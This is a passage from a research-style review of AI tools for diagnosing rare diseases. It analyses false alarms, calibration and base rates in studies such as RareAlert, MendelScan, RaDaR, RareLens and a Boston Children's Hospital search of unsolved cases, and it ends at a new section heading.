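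The specificity of 0.935 may also be too high. In that test of the whole system, on 371 new patients with rare diseases and 916 without, RareAlert's sensitivity was 0.784. The team reports overall accuracy only as a range, from 76.4% to 82.9%, across RareAlert and two groups of physicians. If RareAlert's accuracy was 82.9%, it classified about 1,067 of the 1,287 patients correctly. About 291 of those had rare diseases, so the other 776 were among the 916 without, which gives a specificity of at most 85%. At a base rate of 1%, that would mean at least 1,500 false alarms in 10,000 visits and a PPV of 5% or less.

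The source of the cases may have made the results optimistic. The team found rare disease cases mainly in published case reports, and took many other cases from the notes of a single US hospital. A program put all the cases into a standard format, but a model might still learn to tell a case report from a hospital note.

Chen and colleagues set the alarm cut-off at the score with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This rule ignores how many patients have a rare disease. At a base rate of 1%, it gives the best result only if the benefit of a true alarm is 99 times the harm of a false one. If the benefit is only 20 times the harm, a stricter cut-off would do more good, although it would miss more patients. The team recommends that clinics adjust the cut-off to their resources and their tolerance for false alarms. To reach a PPV of 50% at a base rate of 1%, RareAlert would need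 a specificity of 99.2% with no loss of sensitivity.

It is clearer that the general-purpose LLMs behind RareAlert suggest rare diseases too often. Chen and colleagues asked ten of them, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to rate each patient's likelihood of having a rare disease from 0 to 100. Patients without a rare disease most often received scores of 75–80 (26.0%) or 65–70 (25.2%). Patients with a rare disease most often received 85–90 (34.7%) or 75–80 (26.0%).

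A score of 75–80 was therefore equally common in patients with and without a rare disease, so it didn't help distinguish them. A doctor who took it at face value would think a rare disease likely. The better models still ranked patients quite well. GPT-4.1 would score a randomly chosen patient with a rare disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without one about 90% of the time. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often patients actually had a rare disease.

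Developers can correct poor calibration by checking how many patients with each score have a rare disease and adjusting the scores to match. RareAlert's training included this step, but with data in which about a quarter of patients had a rare disease. A clinic where 1% of patients have one would have to repeat the step with its own patients or reweight the test data to match that rate.

### Counts from real patient records

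Few studies directly count how many rare diseases a tool suggests to people who have none. The clearest counts come from programs that search medical records for patients who may have an undiagnosed rare disease. These programs are not chatbots, but they also look for diseases that few patients have.

MendelScan, from the British company Mendelian, checks the coded entries in family doctors' records against sets of rules for particular diseases. In a pilot between 2019 and 2020, a team from the company applied the rules for 76 diseases to one area's records (Buendia, Shankar and colleagues, 2022, *Is it possible to implement a rare disease case-finding tool*).

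| Stage | Patients |
| --- | --- |
| Records searched | 68,705 |
| Flagged | 227 |
| Flagged but already diagnosed with the disease | 18 |
| Plausible after the company's doctors reviewed the record | 75 |
| Reported to the family doctor | 36 |
| Family doctor gave feedback | 28 |
| Family doctor thought the disease a reasonable possibility | 9 |
| New diagnosis confirmed during follow-up | 0 |

The company's doctors removed 134 flagged patients because something else in the record explained their findings. Similarly, of the 28 patients with feedback, ten had a clear alternative diagnosis, and doctors had already ruled out the suggested disease in another six.

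The final zero is weak evidence, because the pilot recorded a clear result for only four of the nine patients, all negative. Even if one suggestion in three had been right, the chance of four negative results would have been 20%. Two other patients were waiting for a cardiologist's letter, and three had no reported outcome. The pandemic had also stopped the company from sending 39 of the 75 reports.

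Boardman-Pretty, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, tested 42 later versions of the rules, covering 34 diseases, on the records of 39,655 patients with those diseases and two million randomly chosen patients. Most of this team also worked for Mendelian. The median rule had a specificity of 99.9966%, a sensitivity of 3.8% and an estimated PPV of 3.1%.

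An example shows how such a high specificity can lead to such a low PPV. In a population of one million, 20 people have a disease that affects 1 in 50,000. A rule with the median sensitivity would flag, on average, 0.76 of those 20. With the median specificity, it would also flag 34 of the 999,980 people without the disease, or about 45 false positives for each true positive.

A flag from MendelScan's median rule multiplies the odds of the disease by 1,167, compared with about 12 for RareAlert. RareAlert still has a higher PPV at a base rate of 1%, because having any rare disease is much more common than having a particular one. But a MendelScan flag names the disease, so the doctor knows what to test for.

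PPV estimates for single diseases are uncertain because they depend on prevalence figures that are often poor. The PPV of the rule for Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects development and the heart, was 42% using the prevalence from published research and 10.7% using the prevalence recorded in the database. Doctors may not have diagnosed the syndrome in many patients in the database, or the published figure may be too high.

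Symptoma, an Austrian company, used its software to search 350,116 hospital records for Pompe disease, an inherited disorder that weakens the muscles. *An artificial intelligence-based approach for identifying rare disease patients* reports that the software flagged 104 people, of whom 19 remained plausible cases after specialists gave their opinions.

The paper calls the resulting 18.27% the software's specificity, but it is the share of flagged patients (19 of 104) for whom Pompe disease remained plausible, which sets an upper limit on the PPV. If the other 85 were the only false alarms, the specificity was about 99.98%. The paper also estimates that 1 person in 18,427 in the region has Pompe disease, but that figure is 350,116 divided by 19, which counts all 19 plausible cases as confirmed.

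### How well models and doctors judge probability

A doctor can ignore a far-fetched suggestion if they recognise it as far-fetched. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) gives reason to doubt that most would recognise one. The researchers asked 553 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, about half of them doctors still in training, to estimate the probability of a disease in four common situations, before a test and after each possible result.

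In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the same cases 100 times each in October 2023. The table shows its median answers beside the range that published evidence supports.

| Disease | Before test: evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 | After positive test: evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
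| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1% | 3–9% | 50% | 8% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 1–4% | 10% | 3% | 2–11% | 70% | 69% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 20% | 26% | 0–8% | 80% | 90% |

Morgan and colleagues write that the clinicians they surveyed overestimated the probability of disease two- to tenfold, but the paper's figures show larger errors for the least likely diseases. The median estimate for breast cancer before a mammogram was about 20 times too high. If clinicians overestimate a 1-in-400 chance this much, they may overestimate a 1-in-50,000 chance even more, although the survey included no rare diseases.

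These overestimates affected treatment decisions. After a positive stress test, 78% of the clinicians would have treated the patient for heart disease, although the probability of disease was at most 11% based on the evidence. For pneumonia, 73% would have prescribed antibiotics even after a clear chest X-ray.

GPT-4's estimates were more accurate than the clinicians' before a test and after a negative result, but not reliably so after a positive one. In the heart case, its estimate was a sensible 3% before the test and 69% after a positive result. That increase requires a likelihood ratio of about 72, but the published ratio for a stress test is between 2 and 3, which would raise 3% to about 7%.

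GPT-4 and the clinicians also answered a textbook question about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In 1,000 people, the test detects the one patient and wrongly flags about 50 others, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. GPT-4 gave that answer, while the median clinician said 95%. GPT-4 could apply Bayes' rule when the question supplied the numbers, but in the heart case, no realistic likelihood ratio would lead from its starting estimate to its answer.

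The urinary case suggests that naming a disease in the question can also inflate an estimate. The patient had bacteria in his urine but no symptoms that called for treatment. The question still referred to a urinary tract infection, and GPT-4 seems to have accepted that, though some of the clinicians noticed the problem. A doctor who asks an LLM "could this be Fabry disease?" may get an inflated estimate for the same reason.

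GPT-4 is now an old model. Later studies have mostly used smaller open models, which a hospital can run on its own computers:

- Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, asked Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B how likely each of 660 hospital patients was to have sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. Mistral's stated probabilities were off by an average of 27 percentage points for sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, and by 59 points for heart failure, which 11% had. Llama's were off by 77 points for heart failure. With so few true cases, most of that error must have been overestimation.
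- Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested eight open models on intensive-care records. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, estimated each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within a day. Strong signs of worsening breathing raised its estimate by 45 points, but equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26.

Llama's result also shows how unstable such estimates are. When Gao's team added the patient's sex to the description, Llama's average error for heart failure fell from 77 points to 1. A conventional statistical model that the team trained on the same records was off by about 10 points with or without that detail.

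Qwen's response was lopsided partly because its estimates had more room to rise than to fall. After Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this, the imbalance remained for moderate and strong evidence but reversed slightly for weak evidence. They also told the model that an earlier assessment had put the risk at either 10% or 90%, without changing the patient's current data. The higher figure raised the new estimate by 26 points.

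If this pattern holds for diagnosis, a mistaken suggestion could be hard to correct. When a tool suggests a rare disease at one visit, that suggestion may be in the record it uses at the next, leading it to start from a higher estimate and give too little weight to a reassuring test result. Nobody has tested this for rare diseases. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the best commercial models may behave differently.

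Kesmen and colleagues instead expect LLMs to suggest rare diseases too seldom, because they argue that a model gives too much probability to diseases that appear often in medical text. That is plausible for obscure diseases, but the same bias would lead a model to over-suggest rare diseases that doctors write about a great deal. A model could then mention a famous rare disease too often and omit many obscure ones, while its overall number of rare suggestions looked about right.

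### Tools and tests that include only rare diseases

Some tools suggest rare diseases too often by design. RareScale's small model includes no common diseases, so if a patient describes a cold, it can only suggest rare diseases that resemble one. Schumacher and colleagues write that using this model alone "would likely overproduce rare diagnoses".

Phenotype matchers such as Exomiser and LIRICAL can suggest rare diseases too often because they compare patients only with diseases in a rare-disease catalogue. This does little harm in a genetics clinic, where doctors have already ruled out most of the common explanations. It would do more harm if a hospital connected the matcher to every patient's record.

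A prompt can make a general LLM suggest only rare diseases. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, the researchers told each model that it was a doctor specialising in rare diseases and asked which rare disease was most likely, so no common disease could be a proper answer. This prompt is reasonable for measuring what a model knows about rare diseases, but a doctor who copied it would get a rare disease for every patient. Even a milder hint affects the answers, as Fukushima and colleagues found when they presented the same cases as quiz questions or as primary care cases.

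Most of the tests in the previous sections cannot detect over-suggestion, because every patient in them has a rare disease. Suppose two tools each return five diagnoses. One includes a rare disease only when the findings support it, while the other lists five rare diseases for every patient. The second tool may well score higher on 5,213 patients with rare diseases, because it has more chances to name the right one. It would be wrong about every patient with a cold, back pain or migraine, but these tests include no such patients.

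Testing only on rare cases also affects how developers improve their tools. If they choose between two versions by top-5 recall on rare cases, they will tend to keep the one that suggests rare diseases more often. Over many rounds, this could make a tool worse for most patients while its published scores rise. Readers can calculate RareAlert's false alarms only because Chen and colleagues included 114,689 patients without rare diseases in their data.

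### What false leads cost

The MendelScan pilot gives the best evidence on doctors' time. Reviewing one report took between 10 and 30 minutes, depending on the disease and how well the reviewer knew the patient. If RareAlert's flags took as long, reviewing the 722 flags from 10,000 visits at a base rate of 1% would take between 120 and 361 hours. Mendelian sent each practice no more than five reports a week to avoid overloading it. At that rate, one practice would need almost three years to review 722 flags.

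How much follow-up a suggestion needs depends on the disease. In the pilot, a simple blood test in the practice ruled out alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, an inherited disorder that damages the lungs and liver, in three patients. Ruling out DiGeorge syndrome, which is caused by a missing piece of a chromosome, took a referral to a clinical geneticist and a genetic test. Two patients with suspected Loeys–Dietz syndrome, which weakens the arteries, were referred to a cardiologist. Buendia and colleagues concluded that the pilot did not significantly disrupt local referrals, but it led to only three. A tool that flagged 7% of all visits would be more disruptive, because each unnecessary referral to a small specialty lengthens the wait for patients who do have a rare disease.

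Genetic tests can also leave a patient more uncertain. Everyone carries variants whose effects are unknown. If a laboratory sequences a patient because a tool wrongly suggested a rare disease, and finds such a variant in a relevant gene, the result neither confirms the disease nor rules it out. The patient may face more tests and appointments, and relatives may need testing too. The risk is greatest when the disease was unlikely before the test, because the variant is then more likely to be harmless. None of the screening studies counted such findings.

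There is even less evidence on how much these suggestions worry people. Schumacher and colleagues mention the "added mental toll" of rare diseases that are hard to rule out, but they didn't measure it. The people in Mendelian's pilot learned of a suggestion only if their doctor decided to discuss it, so they never heard about many of the false leads. People who consult a chatbot at home see its suggestions without a doctor screening them first.

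When a tool lists five diagnoses, each improbable rare disease also takes the place of another suggestion, perhaps the common disease that the patient has. A longer list could make room for both, but it would give the doctor more to read and less reason to trust the next warning.

### Which error matters more in each setting

The balance between the two errors changes with the base rate. The table applies RareAlert's published sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients in a family practice and 1,000 in a specialist clinic where half the patients have a rare disease.

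| | Family practice, 1% | Specialist clinic, 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a rare disease whom the tool misses | 2 | 111 |
| Patients without one whom it flags | 64 | 33 |

A long list of rare diseases is reasonable for patients in the specialist clinic, where suggesting too few is clearly a worse problem than suggesting too many. The missed patients outnumber the false alarms by more than three to one, and each has probably already waited years for a diagnosis. A false lead also does less harm there, because the staff know the diseases and may have ordered sequencing anyway.

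In the family practice, there are about 29 false alarms for each missed patient. Over-suggestion is the larger problem only if missing a patient does less than 29 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes half an hour of a doctor's time and a miss leads to years without treatment, the misses still matter more. False alarms may matter more if each one leads to a specialist referral and a genetic test. A sensible tool for family doctors would therefore suggest the least burdensome useful next step, such as a question about relatives or a blood test, and reserve referrals for patients in whom that step makes a rare disease more likely.

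Schumacher and colleagues propose that a tool could wait to suggest rare diseases until treatment for the common ones has failed. This would spare many patients needless tests, and it suits diseases that progress slowly, but it suits their own example, a severe bacterial pneumonia called pulmonary legionellosis, less well. They suggest that a doctor might treat flu or ordinary pneumonia first and consider legionellosis only if that fails. But some standard antibiotics for pneumonia do not work against the bacterium, and patients can die while they wait. A urine test can detect the most common type, so doctors need little reason to test a patient with severe pneumonia.

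A tool in an emergency department should likewise mention improbable but treatable diseases that kill quickly, even if nearly all these suggestions are wrong, and leave out equally improbable diseases that can wait. A single cut-off for "rare disease risk", like RareAlert's, cannot separate the two groups because it treats all rare diseases alike.

There is too little evidence to say which error is worse for chatbots that patients use on their own. The effect of a suggestion depends on how the patient understands it, and chatbots' use of words such as "rare" can mislead. Drug labels in Europe use "rare" for side effects that affect up to 1 person in 1,000. Vanderbilt Health reports that when its researchers put patients' questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o, Grok 2.0 and Gemini 2.0, "rare" in the models' answers meant up to 4% on average, or 1 in 25. The models also gave numbers less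 often when a question sounded anxious or the medical problem was severe.

Doctors are also prone to such misunderstandings. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that physicians often mistake a test's sensitivity for its PPV. A doctor who made that mistake with RareAlert would think that a flagged patient had a 78% chance of having a rare disease, when the chance is 11% at a base rate of 1%. A tool could prevent this by showing the probability for the doctor's own setting next to each suggestion, but its developers would first have to measure how common undiagnosed rare diseases are there.

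## Does AI assistance help clinicians find rare diseases?

In experiments, doctors name more rare diseases when they can consult an AI tool, and doctors who know least about the disease seem to benefit most. But most of these experiments included only patients with rare diseases, so they can't show how often the tools lead to suggestions of rare diseases in patients who don't have one.

### Diagnosing the same cases with and without AI

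RaDaR's developers, Chen and colleagues, tested it in a randomised trial. In January 2026, they recruited 84 physicians from 28 hospitals. The physicians had a median of four years' experience, and each received five written cases from their own specialty (internal medicine, paediatrics or neurology).

The physicians first diagnosed the cases from their own knowledge, then tried the same cases again with help. The team had randomly assigned half of the physicians to use internet search alone and half to use internet search and RaDaR. The team told the search-only group not to use any LLM.

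| | Search only | Search and RaDaR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Right diagnosis without help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Right diagnosis with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Average time per case | 3.7 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Average helpfulness rating, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

RaDaR's group led by 21.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.2 to 31.7 points, and took no longer over the cases.

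Eight physicians dropped out, and the team excluded them from the analysis. If the groups started with 42 physicians each, as planned, six of the eight came from RaDaR's group. Even if those six had got every case wrong and the other two had got every case right, RaDaR's group would still have led by 11 points, so the dropouts can't explain the result.

The trial compared doctors using RaDaR with doctors using no LLM, so it doesn't show that doctors need RaDaR in particular. OpenAI's free gpt-oss model came within 5 percentage points of RaDaR's top-5 recall on records from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, which also supplied the trial's cases. A general-purpose model might therefore have provided much of the same benefit.

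The scoring was fairly generous, since a closely related disease counted as correct. The paper is also inconsistent about what the physicians had to do. According to the methods section, they had to give the correct final diagnosis, but according to a figure caption, they had to include it in a list. The same rules applied to both groups, so they affect the percentages more than the comparison between the groups.

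All 50 test cases came from patients with a confirmed rare disease, and the team cut each record off before the diagnosis or the definitive test. The physicians probably expected rare diseases, because the enrolment survey had asked for their views on using LLMs to diagnose them. Since the trial included no common diseases, it can't show whether RaDaR would lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis of one.

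### More right answers and more confident mistakes

After each case, the physicians rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Those in the RaDaR group gave 65.9% of their wrong answers a 4 or 5, compared with 27.1% in the search-only group.

The group using RaDaR gave fewer wrong answers but made more confident mistakes in total. The percentages correspond to 60 confident mistakes among 91 wrong answers with RaDaR and 39 among 144 without it, which gives the following breakdown of all answers.

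| | Search only | Search and RaDaR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Wrong, with lower confidence | 52.5% | 17.2% |

For every 100 cases, RaDaR added about 21 right answers and 14 confident mistakes, and removed 35 mistakes that the physician had doubts about.

Confident answers were about equally reliable with and without RaDaR. At most about 60% were right in either group, and that assumes physicians were confident in every right answer. The main difference was that physicians with RaDaR felt confident much more often. They may have stopped looking once they found a plausible disease on its list with reasons attached.

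Doubt is useful if it makes a doctor refer the patient to someone else. If we assume that confident mistakes are never corrected, but that some share of the patients whose doctors were unsure soon get the right diagnosis from a specialist, the search-only group's patients would do better overall if that share were above about 61%. Specialists are unlikely to succeed that often and that quickly, given how long patients with rare diseases usually wait. The RaDaR group's patients probably still do better, but by less than 21 points.

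Chen and colleagues describe the confidence analysis as exploratory, and each physician contributed several answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain. On their overall measure, the average gap between confidence and correctness was also larger with RaDaR (0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1) than without it (0.39). Trials with planted errors can test more directly whether doctors accept wrong advice.

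### Which doctors gain most

Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, compared specialists with other doctors. They recruited 28 physicians at West China Hospital, seven at each of four levels: recent graduates of residency training, senior doctors from other specialties, haematologists and consultant haematologists. Each diagnosed five patients with different rare blood diseases, in three steps:

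1. The physician read the admission record and gave a diagnosis.
2. The physician saw ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1 and answered again.
3. The physician saw the model's reasoning and gave a final answer.

The non-specialists improved significantly once they saw the list, but the haematologists, who had started well ahead, did not. After the second step, the four groups' scores no longer differed significantly. However, each group had only seven physicians, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

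Seeing the model's reasoning added no significant benefit, so most of the help came from the names of the diseases. This would make sense if the non-specialists had not thought of the right disease but could check it against the record themselves once they saw its name.

Every physician in this study saw the AI's answers, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a second look. The study also included no patients with common diseases.

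When the list omitted the right disease, physicians rarely improved their answers and sometimes made them worse. The odds of an unchanged or worse answer were about 46 times as high as when the list included the disease, but the confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868. Much of this effect follows from the definitions, because a physician can't pick the right disease from a list that omits it, and one who was already right counts as unchanged. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how often the list did harm.

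Physicians also rated the incorrect lists as less useful, but they gave their ratings after the researchers had told them the diagnosis. The ratings therefore don't show whether physicians could recognise bad advice without knowing the diagnosis.

The researchers had first tested seven models on 158 admission records. The best, o1-preview, listed the right disease among its top ten diagnoses for 70.3% of patients. The models tended to do well on the same patients as the admitting doctors, with a correlation of 0.65 between the doctors' scores and how highly the models ranked the right disease. A tool that mostly succeeds where doctors would have succeeded anyway adds less than its overall score suggests. All seven models did poorly on four diseases, including POEMS syndrome, which affects the nerves, skin and several organs. The records of patients with these four diseases contained fewer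 informative words.

An earlier trial found almost no benefit from AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

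That trial is weak evidence about rare diseases because the researchers excluded "exceedingly rare cases". The score also measured the quality of the physicians' reasoning, including the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis and the next tests they proposed. GPT-4's own score came from three attempts with a prompt the researchers had carefully refined, while many of the physicians had little practice with GPT-4. Fourteen of the 50 physicians had used such a tool once or never.

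The two trials' results are consistent if AI helps most when doctors are likely to fail without it. Goh and colleagues' control group scored 74%, while physicians in the RaDaR trial initially gave the right answer only about one time in eight. The trials also used models developed about two years apart, so comparing them can't separate the effect of harder cases from that of a better model.

In the RaDaR trial, the benefit did not vary significantly with the physicians' experience. This is compatible with the blood-disease study, because a doctor with ten years in general paediatrics may have no more experience of a particular rare disease than a doctor with two years.

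### Finding rare diseases among other patients

The RareLens study is the only one here that also included patients without rare diseases. RareLens's developers, a different team also named Chen and colleagues, gave 23 physicians from 10 hospitals a mixture of 371 cases of rare disease and 916 other cases. The physicians first used first-visit information to decide whether each patient was at high risk of having a rare disease. For each flagged patient who had a rare disease, they then listed up to five possible diagnoses.

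Each case went to two physicians, one working alone and one who could consult RareLens. All 23 physicians worked on some cases alone and on others with access to RareLens, but none saw the same case twice. RareLens also processed every case by itself.

The physicians working alone had a sensitivity of 0.369. Physicians with access to RareLens reached 0.569, and RareLens alone reached 0.784. The table converts these figures to numbers of patients and includes an estimate of false alarms.

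| | Physicians alone | Physicians with RareLens | RareLens alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare-disease patients flagged, of 371 | 137 | 211 | 291 |
| Of these, right disease in the first five | 26 | 120 | 194 |
| Other patients flagged, of 916 | about 60–70 | about 60–70 | at least 140 |

The last row is an estimate. The RareLens figure follows from the specificity of at most 85% worked out earlier for its screening model, RareAlert. The physicians' figures come from the same published range for overall accuracy, 76.4% to 82.9%. The paper reports that assistance left their specificity essentially unchanged. Finding 74 more patients with no extra false alarms would raise accuracy by nearly 6 points, almost the whole width of that range, so the physicians working alone must have been near the bottom of it. That means they wrongly flagged about 60 to 70 patients.

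RareLens alone found the largest number of rare diseases, but it also raised at least about twice as many false alarms as the physicians. The physicians using RareLens classified about as many patients correctly overall as RareLens did alone.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that RareLens did better alone than with a physician. They cite a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI were, on average, less accurate than the better of the person or the AI alone. Their conclusion holds for sensitivity and for the full test, which also covered treatment and prognosis. RareLens passed every stage for 21.3% of the patients with rare diseases, compared with 10.0% for assisted physicians and 0.8% for unaided ones. For screening, however, whether RareLens is better alone depends on how much a false alarm matters.

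In a family practice, false alarms would matter more than they did in this study. If 1% of 10,000 patients had a rare disease, and RareLens and the physicians performed as they did here, RareLens alone would find about 21 more of those patients than physicians using it would. It would also wrongly flag at least 750 more people.

RareLens helped physicians even more with naming a rare disease than with suspecting one. Physicians working alone listed the right diagnosis for 26 of the 137 patients they had correctly flagged, or 19%. Those with RareLens did so for 120 of 211, or 57%. The two groups of patients were not identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The result also fits the blood-disease study, in which most of the benefit came from the list of disease names.

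### Corrected errors and lost answers

Chen and colleagues report that RareLens corrected 49.8% of the physicians' screening errors, while the physicians lost 7.3% of their right answers. That is about 150 errors corrected and 72 right answers lost, so the tool helped roughly twice as often as it harmed. The percentages differ by a factor of about seven because the physicians started with far more right answers than errors.

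A "corrected" error in this comparison is a case that one physician got wrong alone and a different physician got right with RareLens. No physician changed an answer, and two physicians often disagree even without a tool.

Suppose a second physician had judged all the cases without RareLens, with the same sensitivity and specificity as the first, and the two made their mistakes independently. The first physician would have missed 234 patients with rare diseases and raised about 70 false alarms. The second would have caught 37% of the missed patients, or 86, and cleared about 65 of the false alarms. In total, the second physician would have corrected 151 of the 304 errors, or 49.7%, almost exactly the rate the team reports for RareLens.

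Real physicians tend to find the same cases hard, so a second physician would correct fewer errors than this. Even so, the 49.8% figure by itself is weak evidence of what RareLens contributed. The rise in sensitivity from 0.369 to 0.569, with hardly any change in specificity, is much better evidence that it helped.

### Answering before seeing the advice

The physicians with RareLens had to form their own impression of a case before they could see its output, and they could choose not to look. Their sensitivity was about halfway between that of physicians working alone and that of RareLens. Some may not have looked, while others may have looked and disagreed. A clinic would need to know which happened, because showing the advice automatically would help only those who hadn't looked.

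A doctor who has already decided that a tired child has a viral infection may look for reasons to dismiss a warning about a rare disease. Psychologists call this anchoring. Chen and colleagues suggest that anchoring and a general reluctance to follow a computer's advice over one's own judgement may have limited the benefit of AI assistance, but they did not measure either.

Having physicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing RareLens's output may also have protected patients. RareLens wrongly flagged at least 140 people, yet physicians who could see its output raised hardly any more false alarms than those who couldn't. If they had read its warnings first, they might have found more rare diseases but also accepted more of its mistakes. The study tested only one order, so it can't show whether the other would be better.

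The physicians in the RaDaR trial also answered before getting help, and they improved a great deal, possibly because few of them had a first answer convincing enough to stick with. In the RareLens study, by contrast, physicians first had to judge whether a patient was at high risk, and it is easy to settle on "probably something common."

### How much sooner could doctors have suspected the disease?

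RaDaR's developers also ran it on the past records of the 113 Chinese patients whose delays they had traced. For each visit, they gave RaDaR everything in the record up to that point and asked for up to ten possible diseases. They compared the first visit at which RaDaR listed the right disease with the first at which doctors recorded suspecting it or ordered a test specific to it.

| RaDaR first listed the right disease | Patients |
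| --- | --- |
| Before the doctors suspected it | 69 (61%) |
| At the same visit | 29 (26%) |
| Not by that visit | 15 (13%) |

One of these patients had lived with fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years, and earlier genetic tests on blood had found nothing. RaDaR listed PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum at the first visit. The patient's doctors thought of it at the fourth, and a genetic test on a tissue sample later supported it. The mutation in this disorder is often missing from blood cells, so an early suggestion could have led doctors to test tissue sooner.

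Most of the possible savings were smaller. RaDaR's average lead was 1.9 months, and only 13 patients had a lead of more than three months. Chen and colleagues say that the lead was 50% of the wait within the hospital, but that figure is the average of each patient's percentage, so a patient who waited two weeks counts as much as one who waited two years. The average lead was about 32% of the average hospital wait of 5.8 months, and only 4% of the average of 46 months from first symptoms to suspicion.

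The team argues that RaDaR might save more time if doctors used it earlier. That is plausible, but the study did not include earlier records, which would contain fewer clues.

The comparison also gives RaDaR an advantage. RaDaR received credit if any of up to ten suggested diseases was right, while doctors received credit only once they wrote the disease down or ordered a test for it. A doctor may have suspected the disease for weeks before doing either. The 113 patients made 545 visits, so RaDaR could have made up to 5,450 suggestions, including repeats. The analysis doesn't count the wrong ones against RaDaR, but a doctor reading the lists at the time wouldn't have known which were wrong.

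The paper doesn't make clear whether the 61% counts the whole list. Its results section describes lists of up to ten, but according to its methods section, the main results use the top five. The reviewers also accepted answers that strongly implied the right disease without naming it.

Everyone in the analysis had a rare disease, so it can't show how many rare diseases RaDaR would have suggested for the other patients in the same clinics. If RaDaR had listed ten for each of them too, doctors would have had little reason to act on the right one when it appeared. No doctor saw the lists at the time, so the 1.9 months measures how much earlier the information was available, and nobody knows how much of that time a doctor would have saved.

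### Searching old cases at Boston Children's Hospital

Some patients have received diagnoses with the help of an LLM. *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (ABC News, June 2026) described how researchers used the genetic data of 18 patients to solve cases that had "stumped doctors for years". That wording makes it sound as if the model solved every case it received.

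A team from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI searched 376 unsolved cases and published the study in *NEJM AI* on 18 June 2026. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) gives the results for each group of patients.

| Patients | Cases diagnosed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early psychosis | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10 of 100 | 10.0% |
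| Neuromuscular disease | 4 of 61 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| All groups | 18 of 376 | 4.8% |

For each case, the team gave OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model the patient's coded findings and a filtered list of genetic variants, usually with data from both parents. The model proposed the most plausible genetic explanation and linked it to published evidence. At least two team members reviewed each candidate. They counted a diagnosis only after a certified laboratory confirmed the variant and the clinical team told the family.

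A success rate of 4.8% is respectable for this group, because specialists had already examined these cases, often several times. One of the patients diagnosed was a young person with early psychosis. The input did not list a large deletion in chromosome 22, but the model inferred one from a run of poor-quality readings and the patient's heart, immune and developmental problems. Further sequencing confirmed that the patient had DiGeorge syndrome.

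Doctors elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but these were missing from the records the team used. That leaves 11 new diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases. The seven rediscoveries still suggest that the model was finding correct diagnoses.

The study also had no comparison group. Researchers keep linking genes to diseases, so re-examining old cases often produces new diagnoses, with or without an LLM. In several of the 18 cases, public databases already listed the variant as harmful or probably harmful. Rerunning conventional software might have found some of those variants.

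The number of false leads is unknown, because the researchers did not measure the workload from false positives or the time experts spent on review. If the model proposed one explanation per case, 358 explanations led to no confirmed diagnosis, or about 20 for every success. The true number could be lower, because the model may have offered no answer for some cases, or higher, because it sometimes proposed more than one gene. According to ABC News, the researchers said going through a case took about six to ten minutes, but that probably does not include the full expert review.

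The model's confidence scores may have helped the reviewers choose where to look first. In earlier tests on solved cases, the average score was 85.6 out of 100 when the model was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer. But the team used those tests to refine the prompts, so the gap could be smaller in new cases.

As in other specialist settings, false leads probably do less harm here than in a family practice, because experts could reject most bad suggestions before anyone contacted the family. The study therefore supports using LLMs to help specialists reopen old cases, but it provides little evidence for giving the same model to family doctors.

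OpenAI's *Boston Children’s uses AI to unlock new diagnoses*, a customer story from May 2026, gives a higher figure, more than 40 previously unresolved rare conditions. That figure may include work outside the study. The study's figure of 18 is better evidence because the study also gives the number of cases searched and the rules for counting a diagnosis.

Kyra, one of the 18, first showed muscle weakness at age nine and learned the cause about a week before her 28th birthday. She has a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a rare muscle disease with no cure. She told ABC News that she had not expected an answer in her lifetime and that "at the very least it's nice to have a name".

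## What do clinicians do when the advice is wrong?

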